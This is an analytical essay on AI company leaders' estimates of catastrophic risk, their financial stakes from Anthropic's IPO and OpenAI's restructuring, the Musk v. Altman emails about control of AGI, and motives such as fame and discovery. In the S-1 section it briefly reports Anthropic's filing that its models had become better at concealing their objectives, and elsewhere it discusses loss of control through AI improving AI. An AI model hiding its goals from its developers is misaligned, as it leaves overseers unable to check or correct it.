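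Catastrophe had a much broader meaning here, though, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. One severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could count as a catastrophe without killing anybody, so the panel's 10 percent figure can't confirm Hubinger's.

### What the numbers can bear

The same problem affects the estimates by individuals, as the table shows.

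| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023–2026 | 10–25% | Disaster on the scale of civilisation, including misuse and conflict | None reported |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By 2025 | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | None reported |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | "Pretty high" | Doom, before people respond to the danger | None reported |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction | None reported |
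| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2026 | "Non-zero" | End of human civilisation | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | By 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | About 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | About 20% | Misaligned AI kills, enslaves or seriously disrupts people | 1 year |

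The period an estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. If the danger is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, the same rate that Jones made up for his model. Christiano's figure is about twenty times higher per year than Hubinger's minimum, though it covers a wider range of outcomes. A number without a date, such as Musk's, could describe an immediate danger or a slow one that our grandchildren might have time to deal with.

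Some estimates also account for people acting to reduce the danger, and others don't. Pichai called the risk high without counting the effort he expects people to make to reduce it. Christiano's 50 percent applies only to the fastest and easiest path, while his 20 percent is his overall judgement. When a speaker gives one number with no such condition, listeners can't tell whether it already accounts for a slowdown or new laws.

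People tend to drop these details when they repeat the numbers. Axios wrote that AI's makers saw a 1 in 10, or perhaps 1 in 5, chance that it wipes out our species, although Amodei's range also covered disasters that most people could survive. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticises Hubinger's 10 percent as a scientific-sounding figure with no data behind it, and she changes his "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

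Hinton, whose figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks that such guesses do harm when people with impressive job titles publish them, because the public hears "10 percent" from a head of alignment science and assumes that he has the kind of expertise and evidence epidemiologists had during Covid-19, when they could study earlier outbreaks. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants researchers to explain the dangers in public without a number. He endorses an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who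 considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear of AI extinction.

Leaving out the number also has a drawback, because "a serious risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in three, and the case for building AI is quite different at those odds. Ibrahim's "not zero" is hard to dispute because it rules out almost nothing. Even people who object to putting a number on the risk tend to make some estimate of it. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, says any figure would be a wild guess, but he also says AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

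Christiano's forecast is unusually easy to check because it comes due in November 2027, but one quiet year would prove little. Someone who thought the true risk was equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent would still put a 44 percent chance on the higher figure after that year. Judging a forecaster's accuracy takes many predictions, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. The numbers are therefore good evidence that the people who gave them take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is.

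### Whether the fear is marketing

Even that modest reading holds only if the speakers are sincere. Hubinger wrote his post a few weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or an attempt to advertise how powerful the company's products were.

Coxon is a poor fit for the theory that fear sells AI. He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He also complained that executives sound calmer in public than they are. Executives' past statements don't fit the theory well either. If fear sold AI, Altman's warnings should have grown along with his business, but they shrank between 2023 and 2024, and Amodei's became more optimistic over the same period.

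The theory could still be true of particular people at particular times. Altman has said that some people use extinction as an excuse for concentrating power, but that this doesn't make the risk unreal, according to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese account of his October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*. But a company that wants customers and light regulation also has a commercial reason to sound reassuring. An outsider who subtracts a few points from every estimate to allow for marketing could easily be correcting in the wrong direction.

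### The reasons leaders give for going ahead

Most leaders point first to the benefits. Nadella said that AI as capable as people would mean eight billion people living in abundance. Altman argued in October 2026 that the benefits of AI far outweigh the harm from misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). Amodei expects a century's worth of scientific and medical progress if humanity gets through the transition. Zuckerberg argued in 2016 that people built planes first and made them safe afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. His comparison works for accidents that leave survivors to learn from them, but not for extinction.

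The benefits Amodei describes, such as a doubled lifespan, could justify his odds to someone who thought only of himself. But he publicly defends Anthropic by arguing that it makes a catastrophe less likely, which even someone unwilling to take any risk for those benefits could accept. That argument depends on whether Anthropic lowers the risk and by how much, which nobody can measure.

Altman told *Vanity Fair* that it would also be catastrophic if AI concentrated power in a few companies or countries, and that OpenAI was taking a practical middle course between the two disasters. He therefore sees a risk in withholding powerful models too, though he has given no probability for it. Coxon says Anthropic believes it must build AI because others would be worse, which is the argument about rivals from the founder's bet.

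Pichai's reason for optimism has a weakness. People will rally against a danger only if it alarms them, and they will be less alarmed if the head of Google tells them he expects things to turn out well.

Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". These remarks could reflect a high tolerance for risk, or equally resignation to an outcome he thinks he can't prevent.

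Google co-founder Larry Page may have had a different reason for not minding the risk. Lovely writes that, according to several sources, Page thinks AI could kill us all and has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense" because he regards superintelligence as the next step in evolution. These are second-hand reports of private conversations. If they are accurate, Page could share Hinton's estimate and still accept almost any odds, since he would not consider human extinction much of a loss.

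### Whether any leader has named a limit

None of these executives has named the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept. Altman came closest in the week of Coxon's resignation, when he said that even a 10 percent risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Asked whether the risk was 10 percent, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate.

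Altman's answers put his tolerance below 10 percent. They also put it above zero, because a month later he called the chance that AI ends civilisation "non-zero" while his company went on building. His limit could therefore be anywhere from 9 percent down to one in a billion. He seemed to deny even that much tolerance when he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop. Taken literally, that would rule out any non-zero risk, and OpenAI would have to stop now. Altman also believes that nobody can estimate the risk, so a 10 percent limit has no practical effect, because nobody could tell him that he had crossed it.

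In October Altman instead distinguished between types of harm, saying that the world would have to accept some "bad things" from AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. He told *Vanity Fair* that society would have to put up with quite serious cyberattacks from models that anyone can download, in exchange for the freedom such models bring. People would survive that harm. He thought that politics, and not technology companies alone, should decide what risk is acceptable, and he remarked that planes still crash even though governments regulate them very strictly.

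Aaronson's 2 percent is still the clearest figure for acceptable risk from anyone who has worked at one of these companies, but he was an academic on leave from his university, and he was weighing the risk against gaining knowledge, not profit or health. Interviewers could learn more by asking leaders the highest chance of extinction they would accept for a specified benefit, assuming every rival would stop if they did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei answered the part about rivals, but nobody asked them what chance of extinction they would accept.

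## What founders and investors stand to gain in money

AI leaders have not said what chance of extinction they would accept, but part of what they could gain by taking that risk is public. Securities filings, sworn testimony and share prices show how much money they could personally make.

### What the founders own

Anthropic's founders have the best-documented fortunes, because the company sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and had to disclose who owned it. The seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 each now own between 237 and 241 million shares, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At the 20 November price of $85, that is about $20 billion each. Each founder also sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, 1.4 percent of what they held, for about $280 million.

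Salaries are small compared with these stakes. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each earn $1.4 million a year. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, calculates that the shares and options Anthropic granted each of them in 2026 would be worth about $505 million if the company reached a value of $2 trillion.

OpenAI is still private, and its June 2026 filing for a share sale was confidential (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), so outsiders know about its owners mainly from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, testified in May that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). That stake is about 3.5 percent of the company, which investors then valued at $852 billion.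 In September, Forbes estimated his fortune at $25.5 billion (The Business Index, *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman*, 2026).

OpenAI's success can make Altman richer even though he has long said that he owns almost none of the company. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. He later acknowledged a small indirect stake through an old fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. His wealth comes mostly from other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. Reddit, in which he held a large stake, licensed its users' posts to OpenAI in 2024.

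Musk's gain from AI is harder to isolate, because xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. In the months before that, SpaceX awarded him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two grants. He receives them only if the company reaches certain market values and meets other goals, including a human colony on Mars for one grant and data centres in space for the other.

| Who | Stake | Value | Basis |
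|---|---|---|---|
| Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 1.4% of Anthropic | About $20 billion | Company filing and share price, November 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | About 3.5% of OpenAI | Nearly $30 billion | His testimony, May 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Almost none, by his own account | About $3 billion in total wealth | Forbes, September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | New SpaceX awards, on top of his existing shares | $650–700 billion if he meets every goal | Gerut's report |

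### What employees stand to gain

Anthropic's share sale also made thousands of its employees rich. On 27 November, its finance chief, Krishna Rao (2026), reported in *SEC Form 4* that he had bought 830,000 shares through stock options at $1.30 each and sold the same number for $90 to $92, a gain of about $74 million before tax. He had more than 11 million such options left.

Companies don't publish what they pay individual researchers, and the best-known figures come from 2025, when companies were competing to hire them. Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. The *New York Times* reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Those offers were exceptional, and the *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average share award that year at about $1.5 million per employee.

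Money may influence these employees more than it influences the founders. A researcher who spends $200,000 a year might hold shares that would let her spend ten times as much if AI succeeds. If she counts only that money, her break-even probability of catastrophe is 23 percent on the logarithmic curve and 2.6 percent with a curvature of 2. A founder with $20 billion can already spend $800 million a year. If his fortune also grew tenfold, his break-even probability would be 13 percent on the logarithmic curve and about one in 155,000 with a curvature of 2, because extra money means so little to someone that rich. Founders have far more say over what a company does, but employees who would otherwise object may have a stronger financial reason than founders to stay quiet.

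### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Before selling shares, an American company must file a registration statement that lists the dangers to its investors' money. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. It said its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might make it harder to measure how well it had aligned them. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

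On 2 November the company amended its warnings to add that AI might "imminently" accelerate its own research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In a further amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic's risk section took up 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Its length is weak evidence that executives fear extinction, because shareholders can sue over a danger that a company left out, so lawyers have reason to include everything. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that Anthropic's section had about 70,000 words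 and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had about 50,000 in its own.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic understated the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. The warnings that reporters quoted also include no probability, so a buyer of the shares could not learn Amodei's estimate from them.

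In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors are therefore paying for progress towards a stage at which many researchers expect a loss of control to become more likely. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and a long pause in development would make that sum harder to pay.

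Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

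### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors faced lower limits. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion.

The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale, but investors might take extreme risks for the chance of that success. It would have reduced this incentive most for investment funds, which can value a tenth billion dollars as highly as the first, and least for people who are already rich.

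In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about a quarter of the company, along with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). But the foundation gave up its claim to nearly all the profits of an enormous success, which would now go mostly to investors and staff.

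### The diary entry about a billion dollars

Musk's lawsuit produced rare evidence of what founders privately thought about the money. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Musk over turning the nonprofit into a company, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, he wrote that this would be a lie if they changed its form three months later.

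The judge quoted the notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer asked Brockman in court why he had not given most of his stake to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken fragments out of context. It said Musk had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and that the talks failed because he wanted control of it. Brockman defended his stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears", according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He testified that donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million, implying that the people who stayed to build the company had created most of its value.

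The entries are better evidence of motive than any interview, because Brockman did not write them for an audience. They show that he wanted to become very rich and that he considered money when thinking about how to organise OpenAI. But he was choosing between corporate structures and partners, and the quoted entries do not mention a chance of catastrophe, so they do not show that he would risk everyone's life to get rich.

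### People who gave money up

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy. A founder with $20 billion in shares would give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion. The founders can revoke the pledges, and the timing and recipients are uncertain (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $390 million at $85 each, into charitable funds (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Anthropic also matches its employees' donations, at a cost of $2 billion in the third quarter.

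If the founders keep their pledge, greed for personal luxury does not explain their behaviour well. But the pledge does not necessarily make them more cautious. Each extra billion adds less to a person's own life, while a charity that fights malaria can probably do nearly as much good with its second billion as with its first. A founder who wants to give money away may therefore value a larger fortune more than one who wants to spend it. A founder who gave away 98 percent of his shares would also keep his influence over the company, because he would still help decide how to cast the controlling vote.

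Some employees have risked or given up equity when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after the terms became public, and he kept them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, two months before his equity would have vested.

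Leaving has not always been expensive, however. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety, and they are now nearly as rich as Brockman, who stayed. They could not have foreseen this in 2021, but a safety researcher who leaves to start a company today knows how it turned out for them.

### What outside investors hold

Outside investors will collect most of the money from Anthropic's success. Amazon and Google together own about $316 billion of the company, more than twice the founders' combined $142 billion. The investment firm Iconiq has put in more than $6 billion since 2025, and its stake is now worth more than $26 billion. Many ordinary savers also own a small part of Anthropic, because funds that track the American stock market hold Amazon and Google.

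If a pension fund keeps 2 percent of its money in Anthropic, those shares do not increase its members' risk of extinction. The same is true for any small investor.

Smaller disasters affect investors differently. Shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay a company's debts. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion after the offering, so its shareholders could lose no more than that through those shares. If its AI caused $10 trillion of damage, most of the cost would fall on victims and governments. A fund with the other 98 percent of its money in assets such as banks, airlines and property would lose money on those too, so it would have a reason to want more caution than a founder whose fortune is all in one company. But such funds have little power to insist on it when the founders control the vote.

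### Whether the money moves the decision

Ownership data can show how large the incentive is, but a founder with a $20 billion stake might make the same choices without it. Personal wealth alone doesn't explain the known cases. Altman says he has almost no stake in OpenAI, Brockman has one of the largest, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give most of theirs away, yet all of them have kept building more capable AI. If personal wealth were the main motive, Altman should have been the most cautious.

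Money can still influence a company even if its chief executive owns little of it. OpenAI's employees hold about a quarter of its shares, and a chief executive needs their support. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave unless he returned. The crisis had put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. These figures don't show whether the employees acted for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board was wrong.

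A comparison within one company would be more informative. Employees receive their shares on different dates, often for reasons unrelated to their views about AI. If resignations and public warnings over safety came mostly just after those dates, that would be good evidence that people had kept quiet for the money. Coxon resigned before he received his shares, but he is only one person. The companies have the records needed to check this for other employees.

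## Letters, diaries and interviews on legacy, fame and control

Altman has spent a decade building OpenAI while owning almost none of it, so he presumably wants something besides shares. Musk's lawsuit made public both Brockman's notes about money and emails that OpenAI's founders sent one another between 2015 and 2018. Many of the emails are about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. Interviews, essays and a biography of Musk describe other motives, such as the pleasure of discovery and the wish to be there when AGI arrives.

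### "Someone other than Google"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with an exchange from 25 May 2015, in which Altman told Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

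Altman was already arguing that a rival would build AI anyway when OpenAI had no staff or product to defend, so he did not invent the argument later to excuse a profitable business. But he was also asking Musk, a rich man who already feared Google, for help. Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page (Fortune 2023, citing Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk).

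In June 2015 Altman suggested that five men from the technology industry govern the new project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world". Altman thought the safest future was one in which many people had AI, but when it wasn't obvious what the good of the world meant, "the 5 of us would decide". He also promised to support regulation, and Musk agreed to everything.

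Musk's fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI opened. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had proposed calling OpenAI "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, according to a trial exhibit described in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

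A few days before that email, Musk had estimated that the yearly chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 percent. Nobody built such a mind in those three years. Musk added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which is sensible advice for a car company but makes a founder in an AI race more reckless.

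### The prize for being first

Only one group can be the first to build AGI, so anyone who wants that honour has a reason to hurry. Suppose a founder expects a rival to build AI with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If he would be equally happy with either winner, he should accept up to 20 percent from his own project. If his own success is worth 10 percent more to him, because people would remember his name, he should accept up to 27 percent. Everyone would bear the extra seven points of risk for an honour that only he would receive.

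OpenAI's early plans show this hurry. Musk wrote in 2016 that the lab had to achieve something significant within six to nine months to prove "we are for real". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became its chief scientist, wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI would need, among other things, the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough money, the group had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

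Brockman argued the opposite in January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he told Musk. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would not destroy the world in a close race to build safe AGI. This resembles Arthur Compton's original view on the risk of ending mankind. Someone who holds this view would rather lose than add to the danger, and a founder who would be nearly as content with a rival's success as with his own behaves the same way.

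Brockman wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. Musk had told him and Sutskever on a call a few months earlier that keeping the moral high ground was "absolutely vital". Both men may have been sincere, but even in private they thought a reputation for caution would help them win.

### The negotiation over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise the billions that AGI would need, and they began negotiating with Musk about forming a company. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk a list of Brockman and Sutskever's concerns. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, though they would accept control by Musk for the first two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

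Two weeks later Musk described the board he wanted. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 people, or perhaps 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He would then have about a quarter of the influence, the least he would be comfortable with. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board truly opposed them.

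OpenAI (2024), which published this email as part of its defence, summarised Musk's terms as a demand for "majority equity, absolute control", leaving out his offer to give up most of the control. But Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had refused to put such a promise in a contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them he did not want that, but they no longer believed him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear,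 so they thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

They were nearly as blunt with Altman. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the thought of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean because it seemed "so hubristic".

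Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that "discussions are over". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but he did not answer the question about his motives.

This email is the best evidence in the case about the wish for control. Its writers had little reason to exaggerate because they hoped to keep working with both men, and they wrote it more than six years before the lawsuit. Brockman's testimony in 2026 agrees with it. He recalled that Musk at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge" (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

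The best-known story from the trial is weaker evidence. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked Musk who would control the company after he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this "hair-raising". But he was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier, and Musk was suing him. By Altman's account, Musk also said he hadn't thought about it much.

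According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he wanted control because he had been burned in the past by not having it and because he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. In his notes from that November, Brockman asked why Musk wouldn't give up on Mars and put his own money into AI if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything. Musk might have answered that Mars was also a precaution, since he saw it as a way to, in Page's words, "back up humanity".

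### When fear of a tyrant raises the risk

People value control most when they distrust everyone else who might get it. The table shows how this distrust affects a founder who expects a rival to build AI with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

| How good the founder thinks a world with the rival in charge would be, compared with his own success | Highest risk he should accept from his own AI |
|---|---|
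| Equally good | 20% |
| Nine-tenths as good | 28% |
| Half as good | 60% |
| A quarter as good | 80% |

The founder in the table doesn't have to be selfish. An unselfish founder who expected strangers to do equally well whoever won would accept little more risk than his rival would. But if he thinks the rival would become a dictator and leave everyone with lives half as good, he should accept a 60 percent risk for their sake.

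The rival a developer fears may fear him too. In the emails, OpenAI's founders expressed fear of Hassabis and then of Musk. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that Altman had been a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. In November 2023 Sutskever and other directors dismissed Altman, and former directors testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Musk, who had warned against one mind ruling the world, founded xAI in 2023. In 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI.

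One way to tell a protective motive from a selfish one is to ask whether a person would accept a structure in which nobody, including himself, had control. Sutskever and Brockman came close when they told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they had no money and badly needed his, so this was a smaller sacrifice for them than it would have been for him. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the founders believed no single person should control AGI. This testimony also helped his defense against Musk, who had wanted that control.

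Leaders of the same companies often warn against concentrated power, as Amodei did in February 2026. Anthropic's founders nevertheless kept a narrow majority of the votes on most shareholder matters when the company went public, although an independent trust can choose most of the company's board. Someone who sincerely fears tyranny could both give the warning and keep the votes if he trusts himself with control more than he trusts the market, but so could someone who simply likes power. A founder's warnings are therefore weaker evidence of his motives than his willingness to sign an agreement that limits his own power.

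A wish for status can also lie behind these arguments. In November 2017 Musk told Brockman that nobody would give a nonprofit the money it needed. Brockman wrote afterwards that if he and his colleagues succeeded, they would "have shown him that we can outperform him" at fundraising, which Brockman thought Musk was great at. In the same notes he enjoyed the group's "great position of power" and worried that it could vanish quickly.

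### How the case ended

After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Neither ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control, which the verdict also left unsettled.

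Like Brockman's entries about money, the emails are stronger evidence than interviews, but both sides chose which documents to publish. Musk's lawyers quoted his wish for the new entity to be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but the fuller call notes that OpenAI released show him discussing how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation. The lawyers also quoted Brockman's worry that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI presents this worry as proof of Brockman's conscience, while Musk's side presents it as proof that he knew what he was doing. Hassabis was not a party to the case, so these emails contain only his rivals' descriptions of his supposed ambition to rule the world.

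The probabilities Musk gave in the emails were about winning. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically. Sutskever described the mission in 2017 as minimising existential risk "by building friendly AGI", but the founders wrote far more about who might end up in charge than about how likely their own AI was to escape everyone's control. The emails show a good deal about what the founders wanted from success, but very little about the chance of extinction they would have accepted to get it.

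### "Technically sweet"

Raffi Khatchadourian reported a conversation between Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom in a 2015 *New Yorker* article. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. At the 1954 hearing over his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that when you see something that is "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after your technical success. He was explaining why he had stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, when the available design looked clumsy, he and other advisers had recommended against a crash programme to build one. Opposition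 faded after a much better design appeared in 1951, even though that design made the weapon more dangerous by making it likely to work.

Hinton's admission is more credible than most statements of motive because it does not flatter him. Aaronson's Faust parameter concerns shared knowledge, whereas the sweetness Hinton describes goes mainly to the person who finds the answer. That person enjoys it immediately, while any catastrophe comes later.

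Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. If that is true, he would mostly have lost the pleasure and credit of the discovery by abstaining. The newspaper also reported that when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. He no longer says that.

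### A place in history

In *How To Be Successful*, a 2019 essay on his blog, Altman observed that the most successful people he knew were driven from within. Once they could buy whatever they wanted and more status had stopped being fun, only a compulsion to make something happen in the world kept pushing them. This fits the curvature economists describe, in which each further gain matters less, except that the compulsion doesn't fade. If Altman was also describing himself, his tiny stake in OpenAI would do little to make him cautious. In his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI, he wrote that humanity's discovery of how to make machines learn might prove to be the most consequential fact in history so far. Someone who believes this would almost certainly realize that the builders would be remembered.

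A founder who cares about his place in history has a reason for caution that one who cares only about comfort lacks, because extinction would leave nobody to remember him. A scientist with a Nobel Prize or an entrepreneur whose rockets are in the history books would also lose the fame he already has, so u0 in his formula is already high. The bet looks best to an ambitious person who has not yet done anything memorable and expects somebody else to build AGI if he doesn't.

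### Alive to see it

Musk said he would want to be alive to see what AI brings even if it goes badly, a wish that might still be fulfilled in a catastrophe. He said this while presenting Grok 4, xAI's new model, which he had just called "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Fortune, 2025). At the same launch, he described making an AI smarter than humans as frightening (Scientific American, 2025).

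The founder's formula counts catastrophe as zero. If a person would get something out of witnessing it, let uC be the value of that outcome to him:

```
p* = (uS − u0)/(uS − uC)
```

Here uC is the value a person places on living to see AGI arrive and end badly. When uC is zero, this formula is the same as the original, and someone whose life would be worth 11 percent more if AGI succeeded would accept a 10 percent risk. If uC were half the value of his present life, he would accept an 18 percent risk.

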